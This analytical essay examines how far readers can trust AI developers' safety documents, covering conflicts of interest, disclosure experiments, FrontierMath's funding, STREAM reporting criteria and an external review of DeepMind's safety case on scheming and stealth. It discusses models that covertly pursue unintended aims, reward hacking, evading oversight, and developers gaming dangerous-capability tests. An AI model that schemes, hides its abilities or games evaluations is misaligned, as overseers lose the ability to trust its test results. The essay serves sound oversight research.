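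Using a model made sense because nobody could have read 133 million exchanges. But staff who read only flagged transcripts can find false alarms, not dangerous conversations that were missed. To judge the reassuring result, readers need to know how often Sonnet misses such conversations, or what people found in a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the report's draft section on misalignment misrepresented, left out or over-redacted what the company knew. Mythos finished its review in 24 minutes and opened it with a declaration of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It judged the section candid and largely faithful, but found part of it too reassuring. It also noted repeated failures in a system for keeping certain data out of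 training, and criticised the complete removal of an incident it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still published the report.

The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise, for the same reason that a developer's admissions do. Even a model with the same blind spots as the models under review could have praised the section, but outsiders could investigate the specific complaints.

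Disclosing only that "we used AI" would tell readers almost nothing. Claude already writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, so it may have helped write much of the testing software too. A useful disclosure of AI contributions would give the model and version, its task, its relation to the model being assessed, the human checks on its work, and the name of the person who decided those checks were enough. Anthropic disclosed much of this for both uses of Claude, and readers can ask for the same information from any developer whose model card relies on AI-graded tests.

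## Declared interests of authors and evidence suppliers

Anthropic's August report could have matched Claude's declaration of interest by stating that its human authors were Anthropic employees assessing Anthropic's products, but readers already knew that. Everyone who writes a developer's safety document works for the developer, so a declaration has to say more than that to be useful.

### Conflict, bias and misconduct

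*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, by a National Academies medical committee, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. A system card author's primary interest is an accurate account of the danger. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and loyalty to colleagues, and most of them are legitimate within limits.

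Suppose an engineer who owns shares in her company has to decide whether a model's borderline score crosses a threshold. She has a conflict of interest before she looks at the score. If the shares make her slightly more likely to decide that it doesn't cross, perhaps without her noticing, she is biased. If she deletes the score, she has committed misconduct.

The committee argues that outsiders usually can't determine anyone's motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. This is its answer to people accused of a conflict, who often say they would never let money sway them. Judging the decision itself doesn't solve the problem, because many of the people affected lack the knowledge to do so, and experts may be able to judge it only after the damage is done. Many decisions, including Anthropic's threshold decision on Claude Opus 4.6, are also close calls with plausible reasons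 on each side.

Two duties can compete without creating a conflict of interest. A biologist may have a duty to give the public a full account of a safeguard and also a duty to keep its details from attackers. If her employer withholds the same details to stop competitors from copying them, it has a commercial interest. Sam McCandlish gave both security and commercial reasons for the cuts to METR's assessment of Anthropic, so a good declaration would state which reason applied to each cut.

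Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee considers how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. Discretion is a particular problem in AI testing because developers largely choose their own methods instead of using standard ones, which leave less room for improper influence.

### Declaring a conflict and managing it

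Declaring a conflict of interest informs readers of it, while managing the conflict reduces the chance that it affects the result. A person with a conflict can step aside (recusal), report to someone with no stake in the outcome, or leave the decision to someone else.

In drug trials, the lead investigator has a lot of discretion in deciding which patients may enter and judging whether the drug caused a side effect. A trial that a company plans to submit to the US Food and Drug Administration usually needs independent oversight, such as a board that monitors the safety data or a panel that rules on side effects.

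An AI developer can't ask everyone with a stake to step aside, because nobody would be left to run the tests. The committee allows for similar cases in medicine, where a medical centre might let a scientist help design an early trial of a discovery he holds the patent on, because the work may not be safe without him. There is a similar case for letting a developer's engineers test their own models, since they know how to get the most out of them. But the engineers don't need to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the developer could give that decision to someone without shares or product duties.

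### What sponsorship does to results

Medical researchers have measured how results differ when a product's seller pays for the study. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and four colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

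| Outcome | Frequency in company-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

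If 60 in 100 independently sponsored studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 in 100 company-sponsored studies did. Standard quality checks didn't explain the gap, because the company-sponsored studies did about as well on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment).

Sponsors can influence a study in ways that such checks may miss, including how they frame the question and "spin" the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). Lisa Bero, one of the review's authors, said there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases" (University of Sydney, 2017).

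A competent methods section therefore gives readers of system cards only limited protection against slant. They should also read the results before the summary, because conclusions matched results less often in the company-sponsored studies.

The ratios don't transfer to AI. Lundh and colleagues could compare company-sponsored medical studies with others, but an unreleased model has no independently sponsored studies unless the developer allows them. Some of the gap may also arise because companies sponsor trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work, although the reviewers attribute it to bias. AI safety documents are also mostly about harms, where the medical evidence is weakest. Cochrane rates that evidence as very low quality, and the confidence interval includes both no effect and a large effect in either direction.

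Employment may matter as well as funding. Among the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor's product in 91.5% of those with at least one industry author and 78.8% of those with none. Companies may assign their own staff to the most promising trials, so the difference doesn't show that employees slanted the results. Still, it is a reason to take employment seriously as an interest in system cards, even though every author of a card has the same employer.

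### When disclosure backfires

Readers who know about a conflict of interest can, in principle, discount the author's claims. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed how this can go wrong in an experiment with 147 students. Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accuracy. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested values. One group of advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate, and two groups earned more when the estimators guessed too high. The estimators learned about the advisers' incentive in only one of those two groups.

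*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) recounts an experiment in which advisers exaggerated more when estimators knew about the advisers' conflict of interest. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate, so disclosure left the advisers richer and the estimators poorer. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning makes biased advice fair. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in follow-up experiments and found stronger evidence for the second, since participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

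Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same effect in 97 pairs of people, where one person advised the other on how many dots in a grid were filled in. Advisers knew the answer was 409, while their partners saw only a small corner of the grid. Advisers earned money if their partners guessed too high. On average, their advice was 29 dots too high when the conflict was not disclosed and 92 too high when they had to disclose it. Partners trusted the advice less after disclosure but still guessed about 100 dots too high, compared with 14 when they didn't know about the conflict.

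Disclosure appears to affect advisers more reliably than the people they advise. In 2019, Sah directly replicated the 2011 work by Cain and colleagues. A database of replications lists the attempt as successful, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made the recipients' estimates higher or less accurate.

System cards differ from these experiments in that developers present evidence as well as a conclusion, and rivals and journalists can criticize them for exaggerating. Some later experiments found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms made disclosure work better. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. They worry more about settings such as medicine, where bias is often unintentional. AI testing is probably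 closer to medicine, because a biased decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold can look like an honest close call.

Disclosure can also put pressure on people to follow advice. In another experiment, 52% of people followed a conflicted adviser's bad recommendation when they didn't know about the conflict, compared with 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it, since that might imply that the adviser was corrupt. An official who meets the developer every month might feel this pressure, though someone reading a system card alone is unlikely to.

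Disclosure worked much better when people could avoid the conflict of interest. In their second experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to be paid for accurate estimates of a number of dots or for high ones. When advisers didn't have to disclose their choice, 63% chose to be paid for high estimates, compared with 33% when they did. The average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it.

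### What employees could usefully declare

A developer's employees have an unavoidable conflict of interest, so declaring their employment is unlikely to change much. Other conflicts are worth declaring because they can be avoided.

The National Academies committee suggests measuring a financial interest against typical income, so for a tester who holds shares, the useful figure is their value relative to her salary. A bonus for launching on time is also a financial interest. It gives a tester a direct reason to avoid a finding that would delay the launch, and a developer could drop the bonus without losing the tester.

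Readers also need to know who could overrule the testers and whether the test team reports to the product team. Testers' lack of shares and bonuses offers little protection if a product executive can reverse their findings. Even without formally overruling them, an executive who sets their pay and promotions can penalize them for an unwelcome finding.

A model declaration could be quite short:

All contributors to this document work for the developer. Of the [number] who ran or interpreted tests, [number] hold shares or options in the developer, with a median value of [number] times annual salary, and [number] have a bonus or target that depends on this model's release or sales. The test team reports to [office], which [does / does not] manage the product. [Office] made the final decision on thresholds and overruled the test team on [number] findings, listed below. [Organisation] paid for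 each outside benchmark. Before testing, the developer had access to [questions / answers / neither]. To limit these conflicts, we [measures taken].

Aggregate figures would protect individuals' privacy, and the committee accepts them for some purposes. The developer could give individual figures for the few senior people who make the final decision.

Anthropic's documents supply part of this information. Its policy identifies which offices make the final decision on a risk assessment, and its separate channel for staff complaints is one measure to limit conflicts of interest. Both known holders of the Responsible Scaling Officer post are co-founders, who usually own much more of a company than its testers do.

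US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose how much of it its directors and top executives own. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore a better place than a risk report to look for its chief executive's stake. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are already listed and publish these figures every year. The rules generally don't cover people such as the scientists who interpret biology tests.

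The same declaration could look different at other developers. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so one model's release probably affects the value of their employees' shares less than at a company that mainly sells AI. If Elon Musk is right that xAI has no separate safety department, xAI would have to explain who can make an unwelcome finding without answering to the people building the product. OpenAI would have to declare its power to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

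### Who paid for the test?

Developers often use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from outside suppliers. These suppliers may have their own interests, and outside reviewers may too.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. The problems are unpublished, which is supposed to stop models from learning the answers in training. OpenAI paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions only Epoch would hold.

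Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December. The first four versions of Epoch's paper didn't acknowledge OpenAI. In the fifth, published on 20 December, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

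More than 60 mathematicians had helped create the problems. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI lab was providing funding, but not which one, and many didn't know about the lab's funding at all. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its contract hadn't prevented it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

The dispute became public in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained in a forum post that the mathematicians had not been informed, as Fortune (2025) reported. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also disclosed that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark and had agreed verbally not to train on it.

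Besiroglu pointed to the held-back problems as a further safeguard. But at about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing that set and hadn't independently verified o3's score. He personally believed the score was legitimate. So Epoch declared the conflict before its main way of managing it was ready.

A developer that promises not to train on a benchmark's problems, but can run the benchmark whenever it likes, can still compare versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, as commenters on the post noted. Nothing in the episode shows that OpenAI did this. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would have an incentive to score low, and could use its access to train a model to refuse the exact questions in the test while still answering similar ones.

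Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for complaints. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This is much more useful than the December acknowledgement, which accurately thanked OpenAI for its "support" but did not mention ownership or access.

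Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and discloses that Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It gives amounts for nearly all large donations to Epoch but none for Epoch's work for companies, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on the developers whose models it tests.

OpenAI could have disclosed the arrangement itself when it promoted o3's score. System cards usually show readers only a benchmark's name and a score, and few readers will visit the supplier's website to find out who funded the benchmark. The developer should name the funder beside the score.

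## Evidence cited for the claims

Readers can tell from a declared interest that a claim may be slanted. To find out whether it is, they have to trace the claim to its evidence, and developers don't always make that possible.

### A ladder of support

A claim in a safety document can have anything from no visible support to evidence that a stranger could check. Developers' documents contain examples of every level:

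- None. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* describes the framework as protocols that "ensure our most advanced AI models remain reliable" and aligned with human values. No evidence accompanies the sentence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, opens with the more modest claim that the protocols aim to address severe risks.
- Asserted but withheld. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI mentioned "indicative thresholds", meaning test results that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. It used them internally and didn't share them fully with readers, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*
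- Described. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes its internal measures of the pace of development, but outsiders can't rerun them.
- Cited. In a 2025 safety case, DeepMind claimed that a model would need some understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm, and cited two publications that anyone can read.
- Checkable by a stranger. DeepMind also released the tests it used in that safety case, so outsiders can run them on any model they have access to.

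Counting a framework's references, and how many lead back to the company's own work, can't reliably place it on this ladder. Some footnotes aren't references. The footnote about competitors in Anthropic's older policy, for example, made an exception to a commitment. DeepMind attaches a footnote to its statement that wider discussion of such frameworks informed its own framework. A source there could show where DeepMind's ideas came from, but not whether it set its thresholds at the right level.

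A developer can disclose its evidence for a claim and still support the claim poorly. DeepMind cited sources and released its tests, but outside reviewers found that much of the evidence didn't establish what the company claimed.

### DeepMind's safety case

Mary Phuong and eight co-authors published the safety case in May 2025. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. Proving that a model has no such aims is very hard, so DeepMind argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't capable of causing severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims were. The argument had a simple structure:

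1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowing facts about itself and its surroundings, and being able to use them) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first premise with publications and with reasoning about how companies supervise their staff, and the second with tests.

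*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked almost entirely from public text. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before they began, and they offered DeepMind a draft to comment on near the end.

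The reviewers used a method called Claims-Argument-Evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence might be a test result, a publication or a record of past events. The argument is the reason the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Reviewers lay out the case as a tree with the main claim at the top, then look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step between claims. This team used a demanding version, in which a case is finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

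DeepMind supported its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth with two smaller claims. The first was that the model did worse than people on DeepMind's tests, and the second was that those tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require. Scores can directly show only the first, so DeepMind also needed to explain why the tests resembled real situations closely enough. The reviewers found that it had attached the evidence to the claim without such an argument. Readers can easily miss this gap in ordinary prose, where a paragraph may move smoothly from test results to a conclusion about the world.

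Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped develop the method, so he has an interest in showing that it works. The team complains in some places that DeepMind broke the method's rules, for instance by relying on an either/or argument. Readers who don't accept those rules can give these complaints less weight. Readers can check the complaints about DeepMind's sources by reading the sources.

### "Expert consensus"

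DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. It labelled the support for this claim "expert consensus" and cited two publications.

One source is a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra on the forum LessWrong. Cotra describes a model that acquires the wrong goals in training and deceives its overseers by reasoning about its circumstances. Barrett and colleagues agreed that this supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness. But Cotra doesn't establish how much a model needs or how to measure it, so her report can't show that "basic" is the right minimum.

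The other is a 2024 conference paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. They argue that situational awareness makes deception possible, but they also discuss failures that don't require it, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. The reviewers observed that DeepMind used the first point and omitted the second.

DeepMind's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Reward hacking, in which a model exploits its scoring system, is a form of misalignment, but the safety case doesn't address it. The omission wouldn't be very serious if DeepMind had limited the claim to scheming, because a model can reward hack without scheming.

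DeepMind cited three more papers on how much situational awareness a model would need, and what kind. Two of them mainly measure it. Phuong wrote the third with several of the same colleagues, and the reviewers thought it gave partial support. Only one of the five publications was DeepMind's own work, so counting self-citations would have revealed little wrong. The reviewers had to read the publications to discover that together they supported, at most, the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

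Two publications can show that two sets of authors hold a view, but not that there is a consensus. To establish that, DeepMind would have needed something like a survey of researchers, or a literature review that also looked for people who disagreed.

### "Threat modelling and examples"

DeepMind also claimed that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In its diagram of the argument, it labelled the support for the claim about humans "threat modelling and examples". Threat modelling means working out systematically who could cause a harm and how.

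Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data for this premise in the paper. The closest was a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, which the reviewers called an intuitive analogy. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether DeepMind did the work and withheld it or never did it.

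The analogy depends on three assumptions:

- Ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders.
- Companies will oversee AI systems at least as closely as they oversee staff.
- AI systems resemble people closely enough for the comparison to hold.

DeepMind itself listed reasons to doubt the assumptions about AI. For example, companies might save money by supervising AI less, and AI can work much faster than its human reviewers. DeepMind was honest to list these doubts, but it didn't resolve them before drawing its conclusion.

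The reviewers offered two main counter-examples to the assumption about people. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let a damaging change through, so no stealth was required.

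The counter-examples also have weaknesses. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion threshold. The reviewers also put the British losses from the CrowdStrike outage at "$2 billion or more", but the headline of the article they cite gives a maximum, "up to £2.3bn". Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's paragraph was about sabotage. They count against DeepMind's premise as worded, but they don't show how often deliberate sabotage would succeed.

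The Société Générale case, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, fits better. In 2008 the French bank lost billions of euros through one trader's unauthorised bets. The bets were deliberate, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. But the trader worked hard to hide the bets, so DeepMind could reply that he was one of the highly skilled exceptions.

### How far the test results went

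Barrett and colleagues weighed each test result by considering whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. The earlier invented example, in which developers call both safe and dangerous models "low risk", used the same comparison. The reviewers gave their verdicts in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective.

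The reviewers found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the kind of stealth that would matter in real use. Their verdicts on situational awareness followed the same pattern. DeepMind had mostly tested the model without the tools, memory and stored instructions that a deployed system has, which could supply abilities or information the model alone lacks.

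There was less evidence than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task. A model that was bad at that kind of task for some unrelated reason would have failed all nine, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. DeepMind had compared the model with very few people and warned that the human scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt".

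### What the reviewers want developers to supply

How serious these gaps are depends on what the safety case was for. DeepMind cited it in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, but Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had affected the decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but if it was a research exercise, many of the gaps are unfinished work.

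The reviewers praised the document as unusually explicit and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the whole field. They also worried that criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. That is a real danger, since a company that only wrote "our model cannot scheme" in a model card would have given them much less to criticise. The paper includes no reply from DeepMind.

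Most of the reviewers' recommendations ask developers for information that the next review team would otherwise have to guess. The reviewers want developers to state which decision a safety case supports and exactly which system it covers, including any tools and human supervisors. They also want developers to identify the weakest parts of the argument, the evidence that would overturn it, and the changes to the model or its use that would make the argument invalid. For each test, reviewers need the full design, the prompts and tools, the pass mark and how the developer chose it. If a developer has to withhold evidence, they want it to say that the evidence exists, explain what the evidence contributes to the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

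The reviewers recommend that the organisation be the author of a safety case used for deployment, which conflicts with the argument for named authors. Their reasons are that the organisation takes responsibility for the release and that people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. A senior officer could still sign the safety case under this recommendation, since that wouldn't expose the staff who drafted it.

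Timing is a harder problem. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. A three-month review would take up most of that period, and this review came out in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. But the team identified many of the main doubts on a first reading, so a developer that invited outside readers early could get useful criticism much sooner.

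### What has to accompany a test result

Most safety documents contain far more test scores than structured arguments, and readers need to know how the developer obtained each score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The standard has 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet all of them with a badly designed test, but readers would have the information to notice the flaws.

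Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three spring 2025 reports: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports are now old, but they show what readers lose when a detail is missing.

A report should identify which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were on during the test. A developer might test an early version and release a more capable one. Safeguards also don't always lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 model did better with its safeguards than without them in two tests.

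An easier version of a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, had not yet recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

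Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. STREAM calls for reports to state the prompting method, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the limits on computing time. A statement such as "We used custom prompting" isn't enough. None of the three reports gave full details.

A score from a small test can be very imprecise. Anthropic's Claude 4 report includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model answered 60% of them correctly, and the questions were a random sample of all those Anthropic could have asked, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 33), or about 8.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 43% to 77%. With 300 questions, the interval would be about 54% to 66%. Repeating the same 33 questions would average out some randomness in the model's answers,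 but it wouldn't reduce the error that comes from having so few questions.

Anthropic also gave no sample question from this test, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. That difference might matter more than the score. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study.

A human baseline gives readers something to compare a model's score with. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison is flawed on the virology test because the experts had taken the harder format. STREAM requires developers to disclose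 such differences, along with how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them.

Finally, the developer should state what result would have changed its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer registers a cut-off with an outside body before testing. A score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score wouldn't prove that the model has this skill, but the developer would have to test further. If the developer chose the cut-off after seeing the score, it could set the cut-off above that score to avoid further testing.

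None of the three reports specified what would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how the results would combine into a verdict. Developers have a reasonable excuse, since the science is young and a rigid rule could turn out to be a bad one. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal much higher risk, and remain free to revise it. Anthropic said in its 2026 policy that it can't yet give highly specific detail about its tests in advance, but that doesn't rule out publishing an indicative set of results.

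STREAM also lets developers leave out of the public report any details that would help an attacker. To do so, they must show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

### How much developers report

For each of 23 criteria, Reed and colleagues recorded the best reporting they found in any of the three documents. This best reporting fully met eight criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the remaining seven at all. Developers could improve their reporting a good deal by adopting each other's practices. For the virology test, for example, only DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

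All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they were grading against, and the developers hadn't seen it when they wrote their reports. The researchers asked the companies to flag disagreements and acknowledged that other people might score some items differently. They also chose relatively detailed reports, partly because some other companies had published too little to compare, so the typical report at the time was probably worse.

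*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database that combines AI test scores with information about the tests and the models, and shows which information is missing. It holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The missing settings were usually the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside party, the outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

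For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When different organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be noise, because Ghosh and colleagues applied the same threshold to small and large tests. Others may come from different settings, which readers can't check if nobody recorded them.

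These figures describe AI benchmarks in general, most of which have nothing to do with weapons or loss of control. Some settings may also be missing because a developer published them somewhere the database didn't cover. Results that came only from the developer were rare on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for AI agents. But outsiders can't produce a second score on a private test, such as Anthropic's 33 questions about biological weapons, unless the developer shares the questions.

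## Reasons for including and leaving out sources and tests

If a developer reports a safety test in full detail and an outsider reruns it and gets the same score, readers can trust the score, but they still don't know whether the developer ran other tests and left them out. Similarly, citations lead readers only to the evidence an author used, so a document can mislead by leaving out other evidence even if every footnote is accurate.

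Authors of safety documents make four choices that readers rarely see:

- Literature: which publications to cite on how a danger works or how likely it is.
- Dangers: which harms to assess at all.
- Tests: which tests to run for each danger.
- Results: which runs, settings and model versions to report.

### Three passes out of how many?

An invented example shows how much the choice of tests and results can matter. Suppose an unsafe model has a 0.3 chance of passing any one safety test, and the tests are independent. If the developer names three tests in advance, the model has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 chance of passing all three, or about 1 in 37.

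Now suppose the developer runs ten tests and reports only three that the model passed. It can do this whenever the model passes at least three. The chances of no passes, one pass and two passes are about 0.028, 0.121 and 0.233, so the unsafe model's chance of getting a good report is 1 − 0.028 − 0.121 − 0.233, or about 0.62.

Suppose also that a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9. It passes three named tests with probability 0.729, which is 27 times the probability for an unsafe model, so three passes raise the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 27. If the developer can choose which three results to report from ten tests, a safe model is almost certain to pass at least three, but an unsafe one also does so 62% of the time. Three reported passes then raise the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

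If the developer disclosed that the model had passed exactly three of the ten tests, the same three passes would be strong evidence that the model is unsafe, because an unsafe model gets that result about 27% of the time and a safe one less than once in 100,000.

Real tests are rarely independent. For example, nine of DeepMind's tests of situational awareness were variations on one task. If all ten tests measured exactly the same thing, a model would pass all of them or none, and the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them. But passing three tests named in advance would also be weaker evidence of safety, because the unsafe model would pass all three 30% of the time.

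A developer can also run a single test on several versions of a model, or score it in several ways, and choose which results to report. METR disclosed how much its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating, but a tester who wanted a particular answer could have reported the result from only one way of counting.

### Search records and advance registration

Medical researchers use systematic reviews to decide which studies to include. Like good guideline panels, the reviewers publish their search terms and inclusion rules, but they settle both before reading the studies. Afterwards they report how many studies they found and how many they excluded at each stage, and they usually list the studies that nearly qualified. Anyone who suspects them of ignoring inconvenient research can dispute a particular exclusion.

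Researchers can apply the method to AI documents too. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) listed models from public leaderboards and other monitoring projects, then searched for reports on them between July and October 2025. They published their search terms, a diagram of the process and their rules for including sources, so readers can see the rules and decide whether they agree. They included outside papers only if these were peer-reviewed, and left out joint testing reports by groups such as METR because those covered subjects outside the study, such as biological weapons.

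Medicine uses advance registration to reveal unpublished tests, which a search record would miss. Before enrolling the first patient, researchers enter a trial in a public register, stating what they will measure and how many people they will study. Readers can then see if the researchers planned to count deaths but reported only blood pressure. The entry also shows that the trial existed, even if the researchers never publish the results.

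An AI developer could register its tests before running them, as drug researchers do, along with the model version, tools, prompts, number of attempts and scoring method. But cheating would be easier than in a drug trial, which takes months and involves hospitals and patients, so it is hard to run one secretly first. A developer can run many AI tests overnight and register only the ones whose scores it likes. To catch this, someone would have to check the developer's logs for earlier runs.

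AI tests also quickly stop being useful. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected improvements in its models. A developer held to its registered list would have to keep using such tests, so it should be free to replace them, provided it records the date and the reason.

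### What developers leave out

Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers published with their models against 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. They looked at seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each source on each subject: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

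Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside papers averaged 2.64. The gap probably overstates how much more open the outsiders were, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for each subject. A paper found by searching for tests of bias is likely to describe one, whereas a developer's report could score 0 on every subject it left out.

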